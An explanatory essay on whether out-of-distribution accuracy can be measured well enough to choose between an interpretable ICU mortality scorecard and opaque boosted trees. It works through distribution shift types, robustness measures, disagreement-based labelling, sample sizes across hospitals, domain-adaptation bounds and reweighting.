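# Can out-of-distribution generalisation be measured well enough to choose between an interpretable and an opaque predictor?

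## The choice between a readable model and an opaque one

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictive model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Most models in practical use need some of this ability. A bank fits a credit model to past borrowers and applies it to new ones, and a hospital may buy a risk model built elsewhere on other patients. Developers can measure quite precisely how well a model does on data like its training data, but it is much harder to find out in advance how well it will do on different data. This difficulty becomes pressing when someone has to choose between a model people can read and one they cannot.

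Intensive care offers a real example of that choice. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built models that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay. They trained the models only on data from one hospital in Boston. One model is a scorecard with 15 variables, including age, urine output and heart rate. A doctor looks up the points for the patient's value on each variable and adds them up. For example, an age above 80 adds 13 points and metastatic cancer adds 10. A total of 36 points means a risk of about 3%, and 67 points means 50%.

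The same team also trained boosted trees and random forests on the Boston records. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and theirs had about a thousand branching points. A random forest averages many large trees, and theirs had about a million parameters. The random forests predicted best in Boston.

Suppose a heart centre in another city wants to adopt either the scorecard or the boosted trees. It will use the model on its own patients, so results from Boston are only indirect evidence of how well either would perform there.

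### What counts as readable

An interpretable predictor is a model whose whole computation a person can read and follow. The scorecard is one example, and a rule list in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is another. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An opaque predictor, or black box, is a model too complicated to follow in that way, such as the boosted trees. An analyst could trace one case through a thousand branching points, but could not keep the whole model in mind and see how the variables work together.

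Rudin also applies the term "black box" to a model that its owner keeps secret, which makes one of her main examples harder to interpret. She compares the three-rule list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that takes in more than 130 factors. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But as Rudin points out, COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short rule list can match an expensive product, but it shows little about boosted trees or neural networks.

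Readability comes in degrees, and Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) note in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* that researchers have no agreed definition of it. A generalised additive model (GAM) sums one curve per feature, and a GA2M adds surfaces for pairs of features. With 15 features, a reader can study a GAM's 15 curves, but a GA2M that used every pair would add 105 surfaces. In the Boston experiments, one additive model of a type usually considered readable had about as many parameters as the boosted trees, roughly a thousand, while the scorecards had at most 82.

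In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how readable models are by combining rankings from 20 experts with a count of parameters. On their scale, where higher means less readable, logistic regression scored 0.22, a small neural network 0.57 and the language model BERT 1.00. The order is plausible, but the distances between the scores depend on weights that the team chose.

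Software can also produce an explanation of an opaque model after the fact, usually a simpler second model that imitates the original without making it readable. Rudin argues that an imitation agreeing with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about it on the other 10%, and that a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust either model.

### How data change between hospitals

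The source distribution supplies the training data and the ordinary test data, here the Boston patients. The target distribution is the one the model will be used on, here the heart centre's future patients. A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on new cases from the source distribution. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on cases from a target distribution that differs from the source.

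When deaths are rare, a model that predicts survival for everyone has high accuracy even though it identifies none of the deaths. Medical studies therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

ID and OOD performance can differ widely. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2019 skin-image challenge in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected clinical variety. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Some models do not get worse. The Boston scorecard had an AUROC of 0.836 on ID data and 0.859 on patients from other American hospitals, perhaps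 because the new mix of patients was easier to rank.

To see what can change, write x for what the model reads off a patient's chart and y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The three standard kinds of shift are changes in different factors of this product. Medical papers often use other names for them. For example, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* uses the terms case-mix shift, event-rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift.

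In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The heart centre receives more patients with failing hearts than Boston did, but a patient with a given chart has the same risk in both places. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, point out that the shift would do no harm with unlimited data and some overlap between the populations, because the correct model would already give the right risk for every chart. Real training sets are finite, and a model tends to fit best for the kinds of patients it saw most often in training. Both the scorecard and the boosted trees are least reliable for the kinds of patients Boston rarely saw, and the heart centre may see such patients daily.

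In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that 8% of patients died in Boston and 16% die at the heart centre, but that the charts of those who die have the same distribution in both places, as do the charts of survivors. Both models then rank patients as well as before, so neither AUROC changes, but their predicted risks are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a patient with a given chart are higher at the heart centre by a factor of (0.16/0.84) ÷ (0.08/0.92), or about 2.2. If patients with 67 points on the scorecard had a 50% risk of death in Boston, those at the heart centre have a risk of about 69%.

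In concept shift, which some papers write as a Y|X shift, P(y | x) changes. If the heart centre treats deterioration earlier than Boston did, fewer patients with the same chart will get worse. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside monitoring system built on Boston data for use at another site, gives this example. According to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, a model of COVID-19 death risk from before the vaccine would likewise dangerously overestimate the risk after it. More Boston data would not help with concept shift, since the relation the models learned no longer holds.

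Hospitals should expect more than one kind of shift at once. In the Swedish heart registry that Elayan and colleagues used, both the patients' characteristics and the event rate changed over time. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive care databases in pairs and found highly significant differences in 18 to 29 of 48 clinical measurements, though significance tests on very large cohorts also pick up differences too small to matter. The mix of shifts may also be unknown when a hospital has to choose a model. The team behind the bedside monitor, for example, plans to estimate the new site's event rate from the first 500 patient-days of use.

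### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin rejects the common belief in machine learning that a readable model must give up some accuracy, at least for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests as opposed to pixels or sound. On such data, she argues, logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as neural networks and boosted trees once an analyst has prepared the data properly. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. She argues that such ties are to be expected because a finite dataset often admits a large set of models with close to the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large, varied set probably contains a simple model.

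Her other argument is that opaque models are harder to repair. One research team found that its neural network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment rather than the lungs. Such a model could perform much worse on images from new equipment. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) extend this argument to any shift in the data, saying that users need to troubleshoot the model in real time and that a black box makes this much harder. The X-ray case only partly supports them, because the researchers did find the flaw in an opaque network. It is a separate empirical question whether people reliably catch errors in a model they can read.

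The opposing view puts performance first. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, writes that the most powerful techniques often gain accuracy by giving up access to the knowledge inside the model. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) summarises philosophers on this side as holding that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that medicine should hold a model to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show they work. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the harsher charge that putting it ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice".

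Some evidence favours opaque models. The random forests led in Boston, though they used a million parameters. When Atrey and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of product reviews, BERT beat a logistic regression on weighted word counts by between 2 and 6 percentage points in all four product categories. But text is raw data, for which Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters, and BERT had already been trained on product reviews.

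Nearly all of this evidence describes how models perform on their source distributions. To justify using the scorecard at the heart centre, Rudin's side would have to show either that it matches the boosted trees on the centre's patients, or that staff who can read it notice what has gone wrong and correct it soon enough to make up the difference. The other side would have to show that any advantage the opaque model had in Boston persists at the heart centre. Its argument from tested performance is strong only if the test included patients like the heart centre's, just as a drug trial is weak evidence about people it excluded.

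Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Under this rule, even a tie would exclude the black box, and whether two models tie depends on which data are used to compare them.

### Why ordinary test accuracy leaves the question open

Dziugaite and colleagues give a clear account of what an ordinary test can establish. They treat interpretability as a constraint on learning. From the set H of all models under consideration, an analyst who insists on readability may pick only from a subset H_I. Let R_D(h) be the probability that model h errs on a case from distribution D. The best model in H can be no worse than the best in H_I, because H contains H_I. But training works from a finite sample and rarely finds the best model, so the error of the model it does find has two parts:

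R_D(trained model) = lowest R_D in the set + estimation error

A smaller set of models can raise the lowest achievable error, but it can also reduce the estimation error because it leaves less room for overfitting. Depending on which effect is larger, the constraint may reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it. The New York ties and the Boston lead for random forests can therefore both be genuine. A test on fresh source data measures the net effect for the two models being compared.

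Every term in that equation refers to the same distribution, D. The heart centre needs to know the error on its own patients, but training selected both models by their errors on Boston's patients.

Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set makes the gap worse, because the near-best models it relies on can make different predictions. Suppose a scorecard and a boosted-tree model are tested on 1,000 Boston patients. Both are right on 850, both are wrong on 50, only the scorecard is right on 50, and only the trees are right on 50, so each has an accuracy of 90%. Suppose also that the heart centre receives three times as many of the patients on whom only the scorecard is right. Out of 1,000 patients there, only the scorecard is right on 150, only the trees are right on 50, both are right on 760, and both are wrong on 40. The scorecard's accuracy is then 91% and the trees' is 81%. If the sizes of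 the first two groups were swapped, the trees would win by the same margin, and the two models would still tie on the Boston test.

Only results from other hospitals can distinguish these cases, and such results are scarce even where the data to produce them exist. Zhu, Rudin and colleagues tested their scorecard on a large database of patients from other hospitals across the United States. In their main table of those results, they compare it with two older severity scores, SAPS II (17 variables, AUROC 0.844) and APACHE IV (142 variables, AUROC 0.871), but not with the random forests or boosted trees. The heart centre can therefore see from the table that the scorecard predicts well at other hospitals, but not whether it predicts better there than the boosted trees would.

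*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, November 2026) says that the question of whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes under distribution shift "remains largely unanswered", although it reports an advantage for an additive model in an experiment of its own.

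## Defining the difference and how precisely it must be known

"Generalises better" can mean several things, and which model comes out ahead may depend on the meaning. Suppose the boosted trees predict correctly for 92% of patients in Boston and 80% at the heart centre, while the scorecard goes from 87% to 79%. The scorecard loses less accuracy, but the trees are still more accurate at the heart centre.

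### Measures of generalisation

On OOD accuracy, the simplest measure, the trees beat the scorecard by 80% to 79%. The scorecard does better on the shift gap, a model's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy, because it loses 8 points and the trees lose 12. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, subtract ID accuracy from OOD accuracy, so a fall in accuracy gives a negative gap. Other researchers divide the change by the ID score, and on that measure the trees lose 13% of their accuracy and the scorecard loses 9%. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) calls this percentage "robustness" and the raw score "performance".

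Researchers can also subtract one model's gap from the other's, which here gives 4 points in the scorecard's favour. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for regression. On two of their 22 datasets, the additive model's performance dropped less but it still predicted worse.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for a model's starting accuracy. They plotted the ID and OOD accuracies of 78 standard image classifiers and fitted a line through them. A model's effective robustness is its height above or below that line:

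effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

Suppose a line fitted to many other hospital models predicts that a model scoring 92% in Boston will score 82% at the heart centre, and that one scoring 87% in Boston will score 74%. The trees then have an effective robustness of −2 points and the scorecard has +5. The calculation requires a test set that is in-distribution for both models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses the case where no such test set exists, which would arise here if a vendor had trained the trees on another hospital's records.

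With several targets, someone also has to decide how to combine the results. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a common procedure, which is to train on all available sources but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each source and average the scores. An average can hide a bad result. Suppose the heart centre has two sites with equally many patients, and the trees are right 90% of the time at the first and 70% at the second, while the scorecard is right 81% and 77% of the time. The averages are still 80% and 79%, but at the second site, where both do worse, the scorecard beats the trees by 7 points.

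| Measure | Boosted trees | Scorecard | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 92% | 87% | Trees |
| OOD accuracy, average of both sites | 80% | 79% | Trees |
| Shift gap | 12 points | 8 points | Scorecard |
| Percentage drop | 13% | 9% | Scorecard |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +5 points | Scorecard |
| Accuracy at the model's worse site | 70% | 77% | Scorecard |

### Which measure should decide

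The heart centre should choose by the target difference, which is the opaque model's accuracy minus the interpretable model's accuracy on the same target distribution. Here it is +1 point. The centre's patients are affected by a model's predictions about them, not by how much better it did in Boston. A shift gap of zero doesn't make a model worth choosing, since a coin toss is right about half the time everywhere and so has a gap of zero.

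The target difference is related to the gaps by simple arithmetic:

target difference = ID difference − difference of gaps = 5 − 4 = 1 point

A smaller drop therefore makes the scorecard the better predictor only if the drop is smaller by more than the accuracy the scorecard gave up at the start. Developers can also shrink the drop by making a model worse on in-distribution data. Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness across domains reduced the drop but also lowered in-distribution accuracy.

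Effective robustness has the same weakness, as Taori and colleagues acknowledge. They tested image classifiers trained to resist small deliberate distortions. On a set of video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among models of one common design, those trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the ordinary version. The team therefore recommends checking that an intervention also raises OOD accuracy itself.

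Gaps are still useful for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether additive structure helps a model extrapolate has good reason to remove the effect of ID accuracy. A gap might also help forecast performance under a larger shift than anyone has tested. If conditions at the heart centre moved further in the same direction and each model's loss of accuracy grew by half, the trees would fall to 74% and the scorecard to 75%. That forecast assumes that the losses grow in proportion, but the two accuracies at the heart centre give no evidence that they would.

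If the centre's doctors would give up as much as 1 point of accuracy for a scorecard they can read, the centre should choose the trees only when the target difference is above 1 point. The closer the difference is to 1 point, the more precisely the centre must know it.

### Only disagreements count

When two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for a patient, either both are right or both are wrong, and the patient adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. When they disagree, exactly one is right. Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which the predictions differ, and let q be the share of those disagreements on which the opaque model is right. Then

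target difference = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

In the earlier example, the scorecard reached 91% accuracy at the heart centre and the trees 81%. The models disagreed on 200 of 1,000 patients, and the trees were right on 50 of those. So d is 20%, q is 25%, and the target difference is 0.20 × (2 × 0.25 − 1), or −10 points. In Boston, d was 10% and q was 50%, so the models tied.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the target difference is at most d in either direction. With more than two possible outcomes, both models can be wrong in different ways, which only brings the difference closer to zero. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), which is about deciding whether an updated model is safe to release, traces the idea of comparing classifiers by their disagreements to the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947. The centre can compute d by running both models on its patients' charts, without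 knowing any outcomes. If d is below the accuracy the centre would give up for readability, it can choose the scorecard without collecting any labels.

In Balachandran's experiments, this check alone cleared 56% of harmless updates. But he mostly compared successive versions of the same model, which he says typically agree 80% to 99.9% of the time. A scorecard and a thousand-branch tree ensemble probably agree less than 99.9% of the time, so the check will rarely be enough to choose between them.

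Without labels, d limits the size of the difference but does not determine its sign. *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, no range narrower than −d to +d is valid for two fixed models. Each label on a disagreement narrows the range. Suppose the trees and the scorecard disagree on 100 of 1,000 patients. Before any labels, the trees could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 10 points better. After 60 labels, with the trees right on 36 and the scorecard on 24, the trees lead by 12 patients with 40 still unknown, so the range is −2.8 to +5.2 points. After 90 labels, split 54 to 36, the range is +0.8 to +2.8 points, so the trees are more accurate on these 1,000 patients whatever the last ten labels are.

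The same team used this method to compare quantum classifiers with a pool of 115 conventional ones on eight sets of shifted computer-security data. They needed at most 33 labels out of 500 to rule out a quantum advantage of more than 1 point. Comparing a single pair of models would usually take more labels, because in their test any one of the 115 could supply the evidence. Such a range covers only the cases in the batch, but the heart centre cares about future patients, so it also has to allow for chance in which patients the batch contained.

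### How many patients

To estimate the target difference from a random sample, give each patient a score of +1 if only the opaque model is right, −1 if only the interpretable model is right and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the target difference D, and the scores have variance d − D². With n patients, the 95% interval is therefore

estimate ± 1.96 × √((d − D²) / n)

If the disagreement rate is 10% and the true difference is 2 points, an interval of ±1 point needs about 3,800 labelled patients and would let the centre detect the difference about 97% of the time. An interval of ±2 points needs about 960 patients, but it would exclude zero only about half the time, so the centre would often miss the difference.

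If labels are expensive, the centre can label only the disagreements and take d from unlabelled data. The trees are right on q = 60% of disagreements in this example, and with m labelled disagreements the interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × 2d × √(q(1 − q) / m)

An interval of ±1 point now needs only about 370 labels. Balachandran proves that no method can do much better than this saving, which is roughly proportional to d. In his tests the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when he labelled cases at random.

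*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) compared two versions of a neural network that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those, which cut the labelling work by 93%.

Labelling only the disagreements reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of patients. At a disagreement rate of 10%, the centre has to run both models on about 3,700 patients to find 370 disagreements. This works well for heart recordings, because the recordings already exist and expert time is scarce. It helps little when the outcome is death in hospital, because the hospital records every death anyway, so labelling takes almost no extra work and the centre mainly has to wait for enough patients. A centre with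 1,500 intensive care admissions a year would need about two and a half years of records under either method.

Testing both models on the same patients matters even more than choosing which cases to label. If their accuracies were 80% and 78% and the centre tested them on separate groups, it would need about 12,700 patients per group for the same ±1 point margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the gain comes from correlation between the models' scores. Some cases are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and subtracting the scores case by case removes that shared variation. The paper is about language models, but the formula applies to any two predictors.

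Publishing a separate interval for each model can make a comparison look less certain than it is. *Explainable Classification Models for Identifying Elevated Gastrointestinal Symptom Burden in Honduran Communities* reports an AUROC of 0.726 (interval 0.702 to 0.748) for logistic regression and almost the same for gradient boosting. The interval for the difference between them was only −0.008 to 0.010.

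### How many hospitals

These sample sizes assume that the labelled patients come from the target itself. A centre that must rely on results from other hospitals faces more uncertainty, because the difference between the two models can vary between hospitals.

Suppose that researchers have compared the models at five hospitals, that the trees lead by 2 points on average, and that the five differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval for the average over all such hospitals is

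2 ± 2.78 × 3/√5, or about 2 ± 3.7 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would barely narrow the interval. If the true differences have a spread of 3 points and each hospital tested 1,000 patients, the interval would be about ±3.9 points, and unlimited patients would only reduce it to ±3.7. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 37 hospitals.

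Even that interval is for the average hospital, and the heart centre may differ from the average. For a sixth hospital similar to the first five, the interval is 2 ± 2.78 × 3 × √(1 + 1/5), which runs from about −7 to +11 points. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the centre's difference could still plausibly lie 6 points to either side of it. If the average were 2 points and the differences were normally distributed, the scorecard would do better at about one hospital in four, despite doing worse on average. A modest number of labelled patients from the centre can therefore reveal more about its difference than many thousands from elsewhere.

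The 3-point spread is an assumption, but validation studies show that differences between hospitals can create far more uncertainty than a limited number of patients does. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, that was tested on 10,014 patients from 12 studies. On average the model predicted 1.02 times as many cases as occurred, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.32. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from differences between studies. With 1,897 cases, the interval would have been only about 4% either way if all the patients had come from one uniform population.

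*Pitfalls of single-study external validation* reports an even wider spread for a model of recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. Its AUROC averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.84 across groups of patients. Testing it in only one group could have made it look almost useless or good, depending on the group. Data from a single setting cannot reveal this variation, as *Developing more generalizable prediction models* points out.

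Both examples concern one model's performance. The difference between two models may well vary less across hospitals, because a hospital whose patients are hard to rank lowers both AUROCs, and part of that effect cancels when the two are subtracted. Reporting the difference separately for every hospital would show how much cancels for a given pair of models.

Pooling patients and ignoring where they came from makes the interval too narrow. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In the Honduran study, the interval for logistic regression's AUROC widened to 0.675–0.772 when the analysts resampled whole communities instead of individuals.

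### When another measure changes the winner

Accuracy counts every error equally, which doctors rarely do. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the models disagree on 100, and the trees lead by 2 points because they get 60 of those right. Suppose 30 of those 100 patients die. The scorecard flags 25 of the 30 as high-risk and the trees flag the other 5. Among the 70 survivors, the scorecard wrongly flags 55 and the trees wrongly flag 15. The scorecard thus identifies 20 more of the patients who die but raises 40 more false alarms. It is the better model for anyone who thinks identifying one such patient matters more than avoiding two false alarms.

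Net benefit is a standard way to build this judgement into the score. It counts correct flags, subtracts false alarms multiplied by a weight, and divides by the number of patients. A doctor who would act on any risk above 10% in effect accepts nine false alarms for each correct flag, so the weight is 1/9. With that weight, the scorecard's net benefit is higher by the equivalent of about 16 correctly flagged patients per 1,000. The trade-off between correct flags and false alarms matters most when the outcome is rare. Net benefit depends on the models only through their yes-or-no predictions, so patients on whom the models agree still cancel out, and computing the difference requires labels only for the patients on whom they disagree.

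Labels on the cases where two classifiers disagree are enough to compare their accuracy, but not to compare them on some other measures. One such measure is the F1 score, common in machine learning, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual and predicted positives. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three cases, only one of which is positive. The first predicts positive for all three and the second predicts negative, so the second is more accurate by 10 percentage points. On the other seven cases, both predict three positives and four negatives. If the remaining three true positives are among the agreed negatives, the first classifier wins on F1 by 0.20 to 0, but if they are among the agreed positives,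 the second wins by 0.86 to 0.80.

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad had a related difficulty when they tried to estimate more than a difference in accuracy. To estimate their new network's specificity, the share of recordings without atrial fibrillation that it correctly clears, they had to assume the old network's specificity and the share of recordings with the condition. They assumed a specificity of 72.7% for the old network, based on an earlier study. When experts later labelled every recording from a separate group of patients, the old network's specificity was 81.4%.

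Measures that use the predicted risks also need labels for patients on whom the models agree. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk die. Suppose one model gives every heart-centre patient the correct risk and another gives half of it. Both rank the patients identically and so have the same AUROC, but the second would badly mislead a doctor talking to a family. Both also predict survival for every patient whose true risk is below 50%, so labelling only the disagreements would miss many of the second model's errors.

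*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows how many extra labels this can require. Kuboyama studied classifiers that accept their most confident predictions first and leave the rest to a person, and scored them by how early they accept their mistakes. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the cases where the classifiers disagreed was always enough to choose between them on accuracy, but never enough to choose on this score. Choosing on the score took labels for more than half of all cases, on average.

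For medical models, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, along with the distribution of predicted risks for each outcome. It advises against F1, which ignores patients the model correctly leaves unflagged, and warns that comparing calibration often takes more data. Before it sees any results, the heart centre should choose its deciding measure and how large a loss on that measure it would accept for readability. Otherwise, a supporter of either model could probably find a measure on which that model does better.

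## Choosing an assumption about how the data will change

Suppose the heart centre has the Boston records, which include outcomes, and 1,000 of its own charts, but no outcomes for its patients yet. It can run both models on all of these, but it can't determine from the data which model will be more accurate at the centre without assuming something about how its patients differ from Boston's.

### Two hospitals with identical charts

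In the earlier example, the models tie in Boston and disagree on 200 of the centre's 1,000 patients. On the other 800, both are right about 760 and wrong about 40. We can imagine two versions of the heart centre that have the same patient charts and differ only in the outcomes of the 200 patients on whom the models disagree. In version A, those outcomes all match the trees' predictions, and in version B, they all match the scorecard's.

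| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trees' accuracy | 96% | 76% |
| Scorecard's accuracy | 76% | 96% |
| Target difference | +20 points | −20 points |

The centre holds the same data in both versions. Any procedure that uses only those data, including methods based on how confident each model is or how often the two agree, will give the same ranking in both versions, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomised procedure picks the trees with the same probability in both versions, so its chances of choosing the worse model in the two versions add up to 100%.

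*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that, without further assumptions, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine a classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine P(y | x) in the target. So no method of estimating accuracy from such data can work for every kind of shift.

Boston's records show which patients tend to die, but they give a doctor reason to believe one of versions A and B over the other only under two assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that patients with the same chart face the same risk at the centre as in Boston. The second is that Boston treated patients with charts like these 200.

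*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how a predictor can fail when the source has no such cases. In the paper's simplest example, every input is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The source contains only odd multiples of some tiny number, all with outcome 0, and the target contains only even multiples, all with outcome 1. Because the points alternate, any cutoff on the line divides the two sets of inputs in almost the same proportions. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none has two different outcomes. Yet the cutoff that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost every target case.

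The same paper proves that this is a general problem. Researchers often add to covariate shift the assumption that the source and target inputs are similar, or that some single model does well on both distributions. Even then, for any learning algorithm and any amount of source labels and target inputs, there is a target on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that errs on at least half the cases. The proof uses two possible targets that the algorithm cannot tell apart, and any classifier's error rates on the two add up to 100%. Versions A and B work in the same way on the 200 disagreements.

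Hospital charts pose a problem similar to the artificial example of alternating points on a line. With 15 variables on the scorecard, few patients at the centre will have exactly the same chart as anyone in Boston. To learn anything from Boston, the centre must also assume that patients with similar charts have similar risks, and someone must judge which charts count as similar. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the target, so the centre's own charts can help once it has accepted an assumption.

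### An upper bound on target error

Learning does become possible when the inputs are similar and a single model does well in both places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, express this as a bound. For any model in a class of models, such as all possible scorecards with 15 variables,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

with a further allowance for having only a limited number of charts.

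The source error comes from the Boston records. The divergence measures how much the two hospitals' charts differ, based on disagreements between models in the class. Each pair of models disagrees on some share of Boston's charts and some share of the centre's. The largest difference between those two shares, across all pairs, is half the divergence. The centre can estimate the divergence without outcome data, in practice by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' charts apart.

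The last term, λ, is the joint error of the best shared model, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any model in the class achieves. Calculating λ requires target outcomes, which the centre does not have, so the centre can only assume that λ is small.

The bound is also loose. Suppose the centre's patients were exactly like Boston's and the best model in the class had an error of 10%. The divergence would be zero and λ would be 20%, so the bound on that model's error would be 30%, three times its actual error.

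It might still seem reasonable to choose the model with the lower bound. Suppose that someone who knew λ worked out these figures:

| | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 13% | 8% |
| ½ × divergence | 5% | 20% |
| λ | 32% | 24% |
| Upper bound on target error | 50% | 52% |

The scorecard's upper bound is 2 points lower than the trees', but the actual target errors could be 21% for the scorecard and 20% for the trees, as in the earlier comparison. The difference between two upper bounds does not limit the difference between the errors. If one error is between 0 and 50% and the other is between 0 and 52%, either can be larger. Two of the bound's three terms also depend on the whole class of models. The class of tree ensembles is rich, so some pair of them probably behaves very differently at the two hospitals, which raises the bound for the trees even if the centre's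 own tree model is stable.

The same terms also give a lower bound, the source error minus both half the divergence and λ, but it is below zero for both models here. To prove a ranking this way, the source errors would have to differ by more than 81 points, the sum of the two models' margins (37 and 44).

More recent bounds fix some of these problems. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that older measures of concept shift compare P(y | x) in the two places, which is undefined for inputs that occur in only one of them. They instead match source cases to nearby target cases and compare the outcomes of the matched cases. Researchers can estimate the resulting bound from data, but only if they have labelled target cases. The bound also assumes that a model's output changes gradually with its inputs. A scorecard's points jump at each cutoff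 and a tree's predictions at each branch, so the bound would be very loose or would not apply for the heart centre's two models.

### Reweighting the Boston records

Stronger assumptions allow an estimate of the target difference itself. To see how, reduce each chart to a single fact, whether the patient's blood pressure is stable. Both models predict survival for stable patients. For unstable patients the trees predict death and the scorecard predicts survival. Boston's 1,000 test patients had these outcomes:

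| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Unstable | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The models disagree on the 150 unstable patients. The trees classify 60 of them correctly and the scorecard 90, so the scorecard leads by 3 points in Boston. At the heart centre, 30% of patients are unstable, and nobody yet knows how many of them will die.

Under covariate shift, unstable patients have the same 40% risk of death at the centre as in Boston. Importance weighting then counts each Boston patient more or less heavily, depending on how much more common that patient's chart is at the centre:

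weight = share of target patients with this chart ÷ share of source patients with this chart

Unstable patients get a weight of 0.30/0.15 = 2, and stable patients get a weight of about 0.82. The weighted estimate of the target difference is 2 × (60 − 90)/1,000 = −0.06, or −6 points, so the scorecard's lead doubles from 3 points to 6.

Under label shift, the mix of charts among deaths and among survivors is the same as in Boston, where 60% of those who died were unstable, compared with 10% of survivors. If π is the centre's death rate, then

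0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.30

which gives a death rate of 40%. The analyst now weights patients by outcome. Deaths make up 40% of patients at the centre and 10% in Boston, so each death gets a weight of 4, and each survivor gets 0.60/0.90, or 2/3. The estimated target difference is (4 × 60 − 2/3 × 90)/1,000, or +18 points. The trees now win easily.

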